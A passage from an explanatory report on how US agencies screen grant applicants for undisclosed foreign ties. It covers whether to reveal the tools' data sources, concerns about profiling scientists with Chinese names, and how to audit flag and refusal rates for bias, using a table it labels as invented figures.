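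The reply does not really answer Kusakawa's objection, because an agency can say that it searches publications, patents and company registers without revealing how much each one counts. NSF already names its databases. The secrecy does make evasion harder. If applicants knew that a tool searched papers thoroughly but gave little weight to patents, a dishonest one could record a foreign partnership only in patents.

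Naming the sources would also help honest applicants. A scientist who knew that an agency used Dimensions could check their own profile for a stranger's papers and warn the agency of any. That might ease the fear of making mistakes on forms, which was common in the Forum's survey. When the NIH director acknowledged that Asian American scientists might feel "targeted and alienated", the Forum's executive director responded that written policies increase transparency and reduce racial bias, according to *Pandora's Box*, a medical journal column.

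### What would show unequal treatment

Fear of profiling does not prove that profiling happens. The best evidence would be each group's flag and refusal rates, together with the outcome of every flag. Flag rates alone could not establish profiling, because recruitment by Chinese talent programs may mean that people of Chinese descent have more actual ties. The table shows invented figures for groups of 1,000 applicants, based on the assumption that applicants with Chinese names are twice as likely to have a link that warrants action.

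| Group | Real links | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other applicants | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% | 5% |
| Chinese names, fair tool | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 5% |
| Chinese names, unfair tool | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 10% |

The unfair tool flags innocent people with Chinese names twice as often as other innocent people. An auditor who compared only the share of correct flags would miss this, because about 16% of the tool's flags are correct for applicants with Chinese names and 15% for everyone else. By the same measure, the fair tool might look biased against other applicants. An agency can calculate the figure that matters, in the last column, only if it records how each flag turned out and checks some of the people whom the tool did not flag.

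Refusals need a separate comparison because reviewers can add their own bias. Suppose applicants with similar research leave similar foreign posts off the form. If reviewers refuse six out of ten of those with Chinese names but only two out of ten of the others, the problem lies in the review.

Small programs have too few applicants to produce this evidence by themselves. With 50 innocent applicants in each group, the unfair tool would wrongly flag about five people with Chinese names and two or three in the other group, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The Transportation Department would need several years of applications or other agencies' results, as it would to estimate the base rate.
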